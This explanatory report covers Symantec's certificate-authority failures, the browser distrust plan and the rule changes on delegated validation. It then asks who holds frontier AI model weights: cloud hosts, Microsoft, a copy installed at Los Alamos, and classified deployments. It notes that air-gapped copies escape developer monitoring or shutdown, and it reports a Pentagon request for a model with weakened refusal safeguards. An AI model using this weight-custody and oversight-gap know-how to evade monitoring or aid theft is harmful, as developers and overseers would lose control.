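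But most of the delay came before the wind-down. Two successive annual audits of the GeoTrust roots, the first covering the year to November 2014, had already recorded that Symantec lacked proper audits for some GeoRoot customers. Symantec later agreed that it had taken too long to get proper audits from Aetna and UniCredit.

### The Federal PKI and "capability, not intent"

Symantec also extended browsers' trust to the US government's certificate system, the Federal PKI (public key infrastructure), a large network of CAs that Symantec did not supervise at all. The government had applied to add the Federal PKI to Mozilla's list of trusted roots, but Mozilla thought the application unlikely to succeed because the system was so complicated and some of its subordinate CAs had no audits.

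From 2009, Symantec regularly cross-signed one or both of the "bridge" CAs that link the parts of this system. A cross-signature is a certificate that one CA issues for another CA's existing key. It let a browser checking a government certificate follow the chain of signatures through the bridge to a Symantec root, which the browser trusted. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the Federal PKI publicly trusted and made Symantec responsible for all of them.

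Symantec does not seem to have intended its cross-signature to make browsers trust the whole Federal PKI. It blamed browsers for not processing the policy fields that the Federal PKI uses to limit what a certificate is good for. Symantec had known of issues with the cross-signature since 2014 and was looking into whether it was needed. But it apparently did not realise that browsers trusted the whole system until an outsider, Eric Mill, pointed this out in February 2016. Even then, Symantec let the cross-signature run until it expired that July. IdenTrust, another CA that had made the same mistake, revoked its own cross-signature about a week after hearing from Mozilla.

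Mozilla stated its principle most clearly in a related case involving two other Symantec intermediates, apparently connected with the Federal PKI. Each had about 15 subordinate CAs, mostly for particular companies, and none of these CAs had a Baseline Requirements audit. According to Mozilla, Symantec said it had relied on its technical controls and on the CAs' intended use, which was to issue certificates for machines such as Windows domain controllers. Mozilla answered that its policy "is based on capability, not intent". If a subordinate CA could issue website certificates that Firefox would accept, Symantec had to restrict it technically or have it fully audited.

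The CA/Browser Forum drew the line in much the same place. It treated any certificate with a particular technical setting as capable of issuing others, whatever its owner intended. A browser cannot detect what a CA was meant for, and an attacker who took control of one would not care. Under this rule, an auditor may spend weeks on a CA that has never issued a website certificate, which can seem wasteful. But the rule proved useful in this case, because Symantec conceded that one customer could issue website certificates.

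By the same reasoning, the four partners needed EV audits because they could issue EV certificates, even though Symantec normally did the EV checks itself.

### Warnings from 2011 and 2015

Symantec had good reason to watch its partners more closely after an attack on a partner of Comodo, then one of the largest CAs. In March 2011 an attacker broke into an Italian company that served as an RA for Comodo and used its access to obtain nine certificates for sites that included Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's page of browser add-ons. Comodo's systems signed them because the requests came through a trusted partner. Comodo revoked the certificates and browser makers sent out updates to block them.

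CrossCert's certificates resulted from bad practice rather than an attack, and they were far less dangerous than those in the Comodo case. But that case had shown that a partner's weaknesses become the CA's when the partner can trigger issuance. Five years later, Deloitte found that Certsuperior had left its validation requests accessible to unauthorized people.

The second warning came in September 2015, when Google found that Symantec itself had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec reported that its staff had made 23 test certificates covering domains of five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), written by a Google engineer, reports that Google found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates across 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that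 nobody had ever registered.

The causes were much like those at CrossCert. According to the report that Mozilla quotes, Symantec's testers could use old tools to order certificates without review, and its vetting staff skipped steps when a colleague made the request. Symantec dismissed three employees, but its other remedies, the retraining and the flag for the word "test", did not stop CrossCert.

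Google's response also targeted Symantec's own operations. Google asked Symantec to explain why its first inquiry had missed so many certificates, and required a readiness assessment and a security audit of the testing tool. KPMG did the readiness assessment as of 15 June 2016 and had no material findings. CrossCert issued the first of its new test certificates four weeks later.

One of Google's demands did help. Sleevi announced that from June 2016 every certificate Symantec issued would have to support Certificate Transparency, or Google's products might show warnings. All 106 of CrossCert's recent test certificates date from after that deadline, which is probably why Ayer could find them in the logs.

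### Mozilla had the audits too

Mozilla had also seen some of the warning signs. Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 were qualified on several points besides the missing GeoRoot reports. Unauthorised employees had been able to issue certificates, and Symantec had failed to review its system logs and to keep physical security records for long enough. Mozilla admitted that it had not objected when it received these audits. It therefore considered it unreasonable to punish Symantec merely because the qualifications existed, and listed them only as context.

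In September 2016 Symantec wrote to Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple that the audits of two GeoRoot partners were unacceptable and that it was ending both arrangements. According to Symantec, none of the four companies commented on the plan until 31 March 2017, nearly seven months later. Mozilla confirmed that it had received the letter and had not commented, though it understood that at least one other root program had been pressing Symantec harder.

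For at least two years, Symantec's audits had recorded problems with outside companies, and Mozilla had continued to trust Symantec's certificates without asking about those problems. Mozilla's silence makes Symantec's slowness easier to understand but does not excuse it, because Symantec knew much more about its partners and had withheld Deloitte's report on Certsuperior.

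## What did the browsers do, and how did the rules on delegation change?

Mozilla asked its mailing list on 7 March 2017 whether Symantec's failures deserved a sanction. Google's Chrome team proposed one 16 days later. Google wanted to limit Symantec's new certificates to nine months and gradually stop accepting its existing ones, so their owners would have to replace them with newly checked ones. Chrome would also stop displaying the website owner's company name for Symantec's EV certificates, immediately and for at least a year.

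The stages depended on a certificate's age. Chrome 59, due in June, would refuse Symantec certificates older than 33 months, and later versions would lower the limit until it reached nine months in Chrome 64, in early 2018. A two-year-old certificate would have worked in Chrome 60, where the limit was 27 months, but not in Chrome 61, where it was 21. Site owners complained that they could not tell when they had to act. Google's post had applied the limits to a certificate's whole lifetime, while the explainer it linked to applied them to the time since issue. Google told readers to follow the explainer.

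Losing EV display threatened Symantec's income. According to Feisty Duck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, CAs earned much of their money from EV certificates because they charged more for them. Google confirmed that even PayPal would lose its EV status in Chrome.

Google did not propose to remove Symantec's roots at once, because too many sites depended on them. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates as of January 2015. In Firefox's usage data, it accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks. Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave most weight to busy sites, many of which renewed their certificates automatically. Google also worried that people who saw many warnings would learn to click past them.

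### Symantec's objections

Symantec disputed the figure of 30,000, complained that Google had singled it out, and tried to reassure its customers. Softpedia's *Google intends to deprecate Symantec CA-issued certificates* quotes Roxane Divol, who ran the certificate business, promising to reissue certificates free of charge. Divol also predicted that Google would try to impose shorter certificate lifetimes on the whole industry, as it had already attempted in a CA/Browser Forum vote that it lost. The industry did move to shorter lifetimes, and the general limit is now 200 days, so the nine-month certificates that Google meant as a restriction on Symantec would be too long for any CA.

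Some customers objected that they would suffer for Symantec's mistakes. One site owner told Google to make Symantec redo its checks and leave innocent websites alone. Another participant answered that once a certificate authority has proved untrustworthy, browsers have to reject every certificate it issued. Neither could tell which certificates the partners had issued, because those certificates were unmarked, and Google did not trust Symantec's rechecking.

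Security executives who spoke to eWEEK mostly sided with Google. David Coxe of ID Dataweb called its plan moderate compared with removing Symantec's roots outright. Kevin Bocek of Venafi, which sells tools for managing certificates, agreed with Google in principle but expected large companies to struggle to find and replace their certificates in time.

### Why new certificates had to come from another company

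Google's staff met Symantec's leaders several times in April and argued that a clean audit does not prove a CA is secure and that a company can hide failures by narrowing what its auditor examines (Sleevi, 2017, *Google's past discussions with Symantec*). They were also worried about Symantec's own employees and systems, not only its partners. Symantec promised Mozilla a counterproposal covering its EV checks, existing certificates, transparency, shorter lifetimes and better operations. Google thought parts of Symantec's offer were worthwhile but doubted that it dealt with all the problems.

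Google had meanwhile suggested another solution, which became the basis of a new plan on 19 May. Gervase Markham (2017), in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, copied the plan to Mozilla's mailing list. Markham led Mozilla's investigation of Symantec. Under the plan, Symantec would find one or more independent CAs to issue its certificates while it built a new system:

1. The independent CA, which Google called a "Managed CA", sets up subordinate CAs on its own systems.
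2. Symantec signs the certificates of these subordinate CAs with its old root keys. Older devices that recognise only Symantec's roots can then still accept the new certificates.
3. A customer orders from Symantec, which may collect the documents and pass them on. The Managed CA checks them and issues the certificate.
4. Chrome accepts a new certificate that leads to a Symantec root only if the chain passes through a subordinate CA on Chrome's list.

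Symantec could keep its customers and its widely recognised roots, but would no longer decide which certificates to issue. It could go back to issuing certificates itself once the root programs had accepted its new system.

The plan was more generous to Symantec than the March proposal. New certificates could last as long as any other CA's if the Managed CA had redone all the checks, and they could keep their EV status. For a few months, the Managed CA could reuse some of Symantec's earlier checks, but only for certificates lasting at most 13 months.

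Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla doubted that a third party was the right remedy. Wilson was most concerned about Symantec's outside partners, and would have preferred Symantec to hire more staff, do the checks itself and submit to extra audits. Google replied that if Symantec's staff did the checks for a Managed CA, Symantec would become a delegated partner that another company had to supervise. Google also thought more audits would not be enough, given what earlier ones had missed.

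The evidence gave some support to both positions. Symantec's worst supervision failures did involve outsiders, but its own employees had issued the test certificates that Google found in 2015. Unlike a partner such as CrossCert, which had no root to lose, the proposed Managed CA had to be a CA whose own roots Google's systems had trusted for at least two years. Google would count any misissuance by the new subordinate CAs against both the Managed CA and Symantec, so the Managed CA would put its own business at risk. Google also wanted the first audit report within 90 days of the first certificate, and audits at least every 90 days for the first year.

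For existing certificates, Google replaced the sliding age limit with fixed issue dates. It chose 1 June 2016 as the main dividing line because Chrome's logging requirement for Symantec took effect then. Outsiders could search the later certificates for mistakes but could not be sure of having a complete list of the earlier ones. Some of the later certificates were still bad, including all of CrossCert's recent test certificates.

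### Why the phase-out took more than a year

Google wanted the Managed CA to start by 8 August 2017, less than three months after it published the plan. On 18 July, Symantec said it had not yet chosen a Managed CA and asked for more time (Medin, 2017, *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal*).

Symantec estimated that connecting its ordering systems to another CA's would take 16 weeks. Setting up the keys could take up to 12 weeks, partly in parallel, because the companies had to buy special hardware, generate keys in front of auditors and install the equipment at two sites. Symantec also used hundreds of people to check applications and to supervise and audit the work, and the other CAs would need similar numbers. Some bidders were willing to take on only part of the volume.

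Symantec had already researched whether a Managed CA could take over its staff. Some bidders instead wanted Symantec's staff to keep checking companies' identities as an outside RA, while the Managed CA checked domains and made the final decision on each certificate. Symantec raised this with the browser makers as a possible change to the plan. It would have given Symantec much the same role that its four partners had recently lost, but without their power to approve certificates.

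Website owners also needed time to replace their certificates. Symantec counted almost 200,000 that would need early replacement if browsers rejected pre-June 2016 certificates on 1 May 2018. It listed another 34,000 that it had issued before June 2015 and would expire after June 2018. Symantec asked for the May date but urged the browser makers to consider February 2019.

| Step | Google's plan, 19 May 2017 | Symantec's request, 18 July | Final plan, 27 July |
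|---|---|---|---|
| New certificates come from another CA's systems | 8 August 2017 | 1 December 2017 | 1 December 2017 |
| Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2015 | 31 August 2017 | 1 May 2018 | 17 April 2018 |
| Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2016 | 18 January 2018 | 1 May 2018 | 17 April 2018 |
| Chrome rejects everything else from Symantec's old systems | No date | No date | 23 October 2018 |

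Symantec obtained most of the delay it wanted. Google chose Chrome 66, due in April, and explained why in a message that Markham (2017) forwarded to Mozilla's list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Chrome 62, due in October, would have given site owners too little notice. Chrome 63 was due in December, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. Test versions of Chrome 64 would have appeared during the same freeze, and Google would have had to finalise the code of Chrome 65 around New Year.

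Several people on Mozilla's list found this reasoning weak. Alex Gaynor pointed out that a company with a December freeze had four months to replace its certificates before the freeze began. Eric Mill, who had earlier uncovered the problem with the Federal PKI, thought Symantec had won better terms through "hardball tactics". Mill also criticised an email in which Symantec told customers to replace old certificates by 8 August. In Google's May plan, 8 August was the deadline for moving new certificates to a Managed CA, and Chrome would not have rejected any old ones until 31 August. Mill suspected Symantec of alarming its customers to strengthen its case for delay, but he had no proof and accepted that Symantec might just have been disorganised.

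Another participant, David Ross, wrote that the world had not ended when browser makers abruptly cut off DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, after finding serious security failures there. Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had served one country, whereas Symantec served the whole world. Bohm's point explains why Google and Mozilla could not act as fast as they had in 2011, but not why they needed until April to reject the oldest certificates, a step Mozilla had proposed for 1 December 2017.

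On 1 August, Mozilla nevertheless adopted dates within a few weeks of Google's. If it had acted first, sites would have failed in Firefox while working in Chrome, and users would probably have blamed Firefox. Mozilla admitted that it would have preferred a different outcome.

The final plan was stricter than Google's May version in one respect, because it set an end date for Symantec's old system. In May, Google had intended to let certificates issued after June 2016 run until they expired, which could have taken until 2020. Mozilla wanted a definite end, and Markham proposed 1 November 2018. Google settled on 23 October 2018.

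### The sale to DigiCert and the final cut-off

Mozilla warned on 1 August that a sale of Symantec's roots would not justify renegotiating the dates. The next day, Symantec announced the sale of its certificate business to DigiCert, a competing CA, for about $950 million in cash and roughly 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares. DigiCert would also act as the Managed CA. Symantec therefore never built the new system that the plan was designed to give it time to build. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) judged that Google's original proposal would have completely paralysed Symantec. Under the final plan, Symantec could still sell the business as a going concern.

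From 1 December 2017, customers could get certificates from DigiCert's systems that would still be trusted after the cut-off. Some had to replace their certificates twice. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explained that an owner who replaced an old certificate with a newer one from Symantec's old system would have to replace that one too before October 2018.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the plan. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that the old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome 66 also rejected those issued before June 2016, and in October, Chrome 70 rejected the rest. Google first blocked these remaining certificates for a small share of Chrome 70's users and extended the block to all of them over several weeks, so that site owners who had missed the announcements would hear from some visitors before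 everyone lost access. Many sites had already replaced their certificates while Chrome 70 was in testing.

Mozilla planned to warn developers in Firefox 58, reject the older certificates in Firefox 60 in May 2018 and reject the rest in Firefox 63 in October. It met the May date but postponed the last step to Firefox 64, released in December, because more than one per cent of the million most popular websites still used certificates that Firefox would have rejected. The owners of those sites had had more than a year's notice. Apple and Microsoft, which do not discuss such decisions publicly beforehand, also withdrew trust from Symantec's roots, but more slowly.

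### Google as judge and competitor

Google was in an awkward position because it made the most widely used browser, had begun to set up its own CA, and was also a Symantec customer. Its websites used certificates from a subordinate CA under Symantec's GeoTrust root. The final plan exempted a small number of independently run subordinate CAs, and by 2017 Google and Apple were the only companies left in Symantec's programme for these. A commenter quoted in sahsanu's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, asked whether the affair had to do with Google's plans for its own CA.

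The evidence for this suspicion is weak. Google and Apple held their own keys and had submitted proper audits, so Symantec's failures did not cast doubt on their certificates. Mozilla, which had no CA business to promote, investigated Symantec separately and wanted to reject the oldest certificates sooner than Google did. When Symantec gave up its certificate business, DigiCert took it over. Google also gave Symantec more time as the negotiations went on, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to drive out a competitor.

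A more serious complaint is that nobody could overrule Google. Bocek argues in Venafi's *Google vs Symantec* that Google was "effectively taking over control of privacy and trust on the Internet". Google invited public comments through its process for changing Chrome's web features, but then skipped the usual approval step and treated the matter as a product decision. It also negotiated with Symantec partly in private. Symantec could argue with Google but could not appeal to an independent body. Mozilla disagreed about the date but felt it had to follow Google.

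Still, a browser maker has to decide which CAs its software trusts, and a binding appeal could force it to expose users to a CA it considers unsafe. Outsiders could partly check Google's reasons because the investigation's public record included Symantec's answers and the partners' audits. Critics on Mozilla's mailing list used these documents to argue that Google was being too lenient.

### Which checks a CA may still delegate

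Distrusting Symantec dealt with only one CA, and the rules that had let it delegate so much work still applied to all the others. Until 2017, the Baseline Requirements allowed a CA to delegate any or all of the checks on an applicant, including the check of domain control.

In March, Markham (*Symantec*, 2017) suggested four changes to Mozilla's own policy. For each RA, a CA would use a separate intermediate CA bearing the RA's name to issue the certificates that RA had checked, so that browsers could block that RA alone. A CA's internal quality tests would have to cover its RAs' certificates. A CA would show Mozilla every qualified audit, even if it intended to fix the problems and repeat the audit. If an audit cast doubt on domain checks, the CA would have to redo them for all the certificates affected.

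Ryan Sleevi of Google wanted to go further and abolish the role. Sleevi argued that Symantec's partners had been able to do almost everything a subordinate CA could, but with weaker audits and less public disclosure. Any outsider that took part in issuing certificates should therefore be a subordinate CA and meet the full requirements. Bohm objected that this would be wasteful for partners with small tasks. For example, someone who only looked up a CA's daily list of companies in a local register would need a full CA audit. The example is fair, but it describes a far more limited job than CrossCert's.

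On the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Peter Bowen proposed deleting the category of "delegated third party" from the Baseline Requirements. Markham (2017), in *Forbid DTPs from doing Domain/IP Ownership Validation ballot draft*, took this to mean that CAs could still use outside help if their own audits covered it. If a CA found that impractical, it would have to do the work itself.

The Forum chose a narrower reform, which barred CAs from delegating checks of who controls a domain or IP address. Markham (2017) proposed it on 26 June in *Ballot 204*, and Sleevi and Microsoft's Mike Reilly endorsed it. Hall (2017), in *Results on Ballot 204*, reported on 12 July that it had passed with the support of 12 CAs and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla). No one voted against it, one CA abstained, and Symantec did not vote. After a review period that ended on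 11 August, the ban became part of the Baseline Requirements, where it remains.

The ballot also changed the audit rules. Previously, a CA didn't need an audit report on a partner if it confirmed the partner's domain checks through certain other procedures. The Forum deleted these alternatives because CAs now had to make the domain checks themselves. A CA must have an audit report on every outside partner that still checks applicants for it, unless the partner is a business approving certificates for its own verified domains.

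The Forum also redefined a delegated third party as someone whose work falls outside the CA's own audit, partly adopting Bowen's idea. A contractor can apparently still check domains if the CA's audit covers the contractor's work. The ban therefore depends less on who employs the people doing the checks than on whether the root programs will receive an audit that covers them.

Markham did not mention Symantec in the ballot, but the case very probably prompted it. He had led Mozilla's investigation and had begun drafting the ban by April. The ballot's stated reason was that auditors might not have to examine delegated domain checks and that, even if they did, the root programs might never see the results. The latter had happened with Deloitte's report on Certsuperior.

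The new rule might have prevented only a small share of CrossCert's 127 test certificates, since at most 11 had a suspect domain name. In the other 116, the obvious fault was a company named "test", and a CA may still let a partner check company names. The rule does remove the more dangerous error, an unchecked domain name. A partner may still be able to trigger issuance, but only for domains that the CA has verified.

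The Forum left other weaknesses in place. The exemption from quarterly sampling that Symantec had relied on still applies. The ballot included none of Markham's four suggestions from March. If another partner failed as CrossCert did, a browser maker might again be unable to block that partner's certificates without blocking those of the CA's other customers.

Mozilla later extended the ban to certificates for signing and encrypting email. Thayer (2019) pointed out in *Policy 2.7 Proposal* that the Baseline Requirements did not cover these certificates, although Mozilla already listed the delegation of email checks as a forbidden practice. According to Mozilla's *Delegation of Domain / Email Validation to Third Parties*, its root store policy now bars a CA from delegating "validation of the domain portion of an email address". This change did not directly involve Symantec's partners, but it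 applies the principle of the 2017 ballot to another kind of certificate.

Changes to the audit reports have taken longer. In its May 2017 plan, Google reserved the right to ask Symantec for a report describing the auditor's tests and their results. Mozilla's general requirement for fuller reports comes ten years later.

### How root programs act now

Google's treatment of Entrust, another long-established CA, shows how much easier it has become for browsers to distrust a CA. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The cut-off came in November, less than five months later, and Mozilla set its own for the end of that month. Unlike in Symantec's case, outside partners were not the issue. Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another CA, SSL.com, much as Symantec was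 supposed to do with a Managed CA, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

Google could move faster because it did not have to make Entrust's customers replace their existing certificates early. By 2024 certificates lasted no more than 13 months, whereas some of Symantec's had lasted more than three years. Chrome also required every CA to log its certificates publicly, so it could tell old certificates from new ones by their log dates, and Entrust could not evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates.

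## Who besides the developer has access to frontier model weights?

Nobody keeps a public log of who holds copies of an AI model's weights, like the logs that let Google date each certificate when Chrome cut off Entrust. Outsiders have to piece this together from cloud companies' help pages, stock-market filings, government announcements and a little investigative reporting. These sources show that cloud companies hold the weights of leading closed models (models whose developers don't publish the weights) and that at least one government laboratory has received a set. Government testers seem instead to send questions to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

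### How a closed model runs in another company's data centre

Before a cloud company can run a closed model, the developer has to give it a copy of the weights. The company stores these, normally as encrypted files. When a server starts up, it decrypts the files and loads the weights into the memory of its accelerator chips, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. A large model takes up several chips. For example, a one-terabyte model would need at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice, because the chips also have to hold data from users' conversations.

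The weights stay in the chips' memory while the server runs. When a user sends a message, the chips calculate a reply one word fragment at a time, and only the text goes back to the user. A popular model needs many groups of chips, often in several regions, and each group loads its own complete copy of the weights.

Encryption on disk protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but it does little against a person who controls the running server, because the server needs the key. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how Amazon's cloud business encrypts models that customers have adapted there. By default, AWS uses keys that it owns. A customer can manage the key instead, but AWS's software then creates a permission that lets the software use the customer's key. AWS may handle the keys for developers' original models differently, but its servers must still be able to read the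 weights to run them.

AWS sells Claude and other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs the models in a separate deployment account for each model developer, and the developers cannot access these accounts. The Bedrock service team owns and operates the account in which the models run, according to a post on AWS Community. AWS therefore has custody of the weights and administers the machines that run the models.

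A 2024 answer to *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* on Amazon's user forum, AWS re:Post, quotes an earlier description of how model weights reached Bedrock. Each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's account could call the models, but the escrow account could not access Bedrock's accounts or customers' prompts.

AWS offers this separation as a benefit to customers, who may not want Anthropic to read their prompts. But it also means Anthropic apparently cannot log in to the Bedrock machines that hold its weights to check how AWS runs them. It has to rely on its contract and on what AWS reports.

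The separation also affects who supervises users. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers allow access to their models only if Amazon's staff can review what customers do with them. Amazon reviews the content within its own systems and does not show it to the developer, so a developer that wants a person to check for misuse of those models depends on Amazon's employees.

### Rented machines and resold models

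Developers also rent computing capacity from cloud companies and run their own software on it. The cloud company owns the building and the chips, while the developer's engineers usually manage the model. The cloud company still has custody of the weights.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that Anthropic has deliberately divided its computing among AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer Cape Fear Advisors, traces some of these deals through the suppliers' filings. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres, under an agreement that runs through May 2029. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to trace because each supplier reports them within a total. OpenAI has also signed large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave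 and Amazon.

These contracts show where a developer has computing power, but not which weights it keeps there. A cluster might train a new model, serve an old one or prepare data. A supplier on this scale presumably has some of the developer's weights on its machines, since both training and serving need them. But developers don't publish which sites hold which models. They have good reason not to, since such a list would help a thief, but without it outsiders can't tell how many parties hold the weights.

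Google owns its data centres, so it needs no outside host for Gemini, its own family of models. But it is an outside custodian of Claude, which it offers to its cloud customers as a managed service.

A company can also sell access to a model without holding its weights. When Microsoft added Claude to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, it told customers that the model ran outside Microsoft's own environments. Copilot passed the user's request to Claude and displayed the answer. A reseller in this position has neither custody of the weights nor privileged access to the model, even though its name is on the product.

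### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's models

Microsoft is unusual because its contract with OpenAI gives it rights in the technology as well as the job of hosting it. The companies published the main terms in a joint statement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27 per cent.

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research IP", the confidential methods behind the models, end when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first.

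Microsoft and OpenAI excluded model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from research IP, so Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of OpenAI's products for the longer period. But they classified models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use as research IP. On a plain reading, Microsoft has rights even to models that OpenAI never releases, though for a shorter period.

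Microsoft almost certainly has the weights of the models it sells on Azure, its cloud. Its customer documentation states that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment and that this service does not interact with the services OpenAI runs, such as ChatGPT. The service could hardly work that way without its own copy of the weights.

It is less clear whether Microsoft has copies of OpenAI's unreleased models, since a right to use a model does not prove that anyone has delivered a copy. OpenAI and Microsoft did not explain in their joint statement when OpenAI must hand over weights, who at Microsoft may open them, or what Microsoft must do with its copies when its rights end. These details matter more than they would for a company that only rents out servers, because Microsoft has research teams that build competing models.

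### Briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI has also placed a model on a computer that a customer controls. Los Alamos National Laboratory designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the US government. The laboratory announced on 30 January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

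According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. Vox's reporter, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory the following January. He did not identify the guards' employer, so they could have worked for OpenAI, the laboratory or a contractor.

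Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have both confirmed the installation, but not the briefcases. Los Alamos reported on 28 August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network, as a resource shared with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed that the company had deployed advanced reasoning models on Venado.

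Los Alamos therefore holds the model's weights, while scientists at the other two laboratories can only use the model. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the government's National Nuclear Security Administration, so the people who look after the machine day to day presumably work for Triad.

The laboratory is presumably responsible for guarding the weights now that they are on Venado. Neither it nor OpenAI has said publicly who may copy the files, whether OpenAI can inspect the machine, or what happened to the drives in the briefcases. The laboratory already protects nuclear secrets, and its guarding and vetting are probably stricter than at most commercial data centres. But these measures exist to protect government secrets, and OpenAI has not explained how they apply to its weights.

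Vox reported that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. This makes remote theft much harder, but it also means that OpenAI cannot remotely monitor how people use the model, shut it off, or notice if someone copies the weights. Anthropic relies partly on the long time it takes to move a large file over a slow connection, but that defence doesn't help against someone inside the building with a portable drive. A few people can easily carry a frontier model, as the briefcases showed.

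The copy is still in use. One year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories had increased their use of the models on Venado. It is unclear whether OpenAI has delivered newer weights in the same way.

### Other government and customer networks

Most government customers don't need their own copy of the weights. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, offers its staff a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions. Its *SandiaAI chat* describes the chatbot as the laboratory's own instance of ChatGPT, in its own "box" on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This keeps Sandia's questions apart from those of other customers, but the weights are presumably still on Microsoft's machines. Sandia's scientists also use another OpenAI model, which Los Alamos holds.

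The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, serves far more people. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the platform, which three million civilian and military staff use and which already offered other developers' models. The Pentagon can provide this without holding any weights, because commercial cloud companies run separate data centres for government work.

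Commercial companies also host models for classified work. In November 2024 Anthropic, AWS and the software company Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Claude would run in a Palantir system hosted by AWS and approved for information classified up to "secret". The weights are on a classified network, but AWS runs the machines.

During a dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, Anthropic told a court that it could not alter Claude or switch it off once the military was running it, and that it could deliver an update only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was answering the charge that it might sabotage military operations. But its account is consistent with running Claude on a network that Anthropic's staff cannot enter.

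Some government customers may also get privileged model access. The Intercept, a news website, sued to obtain Pentagon records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between these companies and the military. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, according to the records, the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that rarely refuses has weaker safeguards than the public version, whoever holds its weights. The request alone doesn't prove that OpenAI supplied such a model.

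Google sells a version of Gemini for data centres that its customers control. In August 2025 it released Gemini for the "air-gapped" form of Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that works without a connection to the internet or to Google. The weights must be on that equipment, because the model could not run there otherwise.

Google and the chip maker Nvidia have promoted confidential computing for such installations, in which chips keep data encrypted while they work on it. Before a server receives the key to the weights, its hardware must produce a signed report that the server is running approved software. If this works as intended, the customer has the machine in its building but cannot read the weights. The protection depends on the chip maker's design withstanding an attacker who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time.

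Apple may be the largest private example. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. This suggests that Apple holds weights derived from Gemini, though the companies have not published the terms on which Google supplied them.

### What government testers receive

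The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Neither has the legal power to demand access to a model, so both depend on agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after their release.

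Anthropic names both institutes among its outside testers. It says it runs its own evaluations on its own infrastructure, while external evaluations go through an API, which lets a tester's software send questions to the model and receive answers. Anthropic does not keep the content of tests that qualify, which matters to a government tester because its questions about weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be sensitive. The models also have two-party controls, which prevent anyone from gaining access alone.

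An API can still provide more access than the public gets. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving the two institutes several versions of its systems, from fully protected ones to ones with no safeguards, and internal details of how the safeguards worked. The institutes had privileged access to the models, but the weights stayed with Anthropic and its cloud providers.

With the weights, testers could retrain a model to find out what a thief could make it do, examine its internal calculations, and confirm that a later version was the same as the one they had tested. With only API access, they have to trust the developer about which model is answering, but an institute that never receives the weights cannot leak them.

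Anthropic's explanation is the clearest evidence on this point, but it covers only Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google probably don't share their weights with the institutes either, because API access for testing is simpler and safer for both sides. There is no public sign that either institute has received the weights of a closed model.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a further channel for government access. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it is meant to work:

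1. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer to let it use a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets early access.
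4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of its general release.

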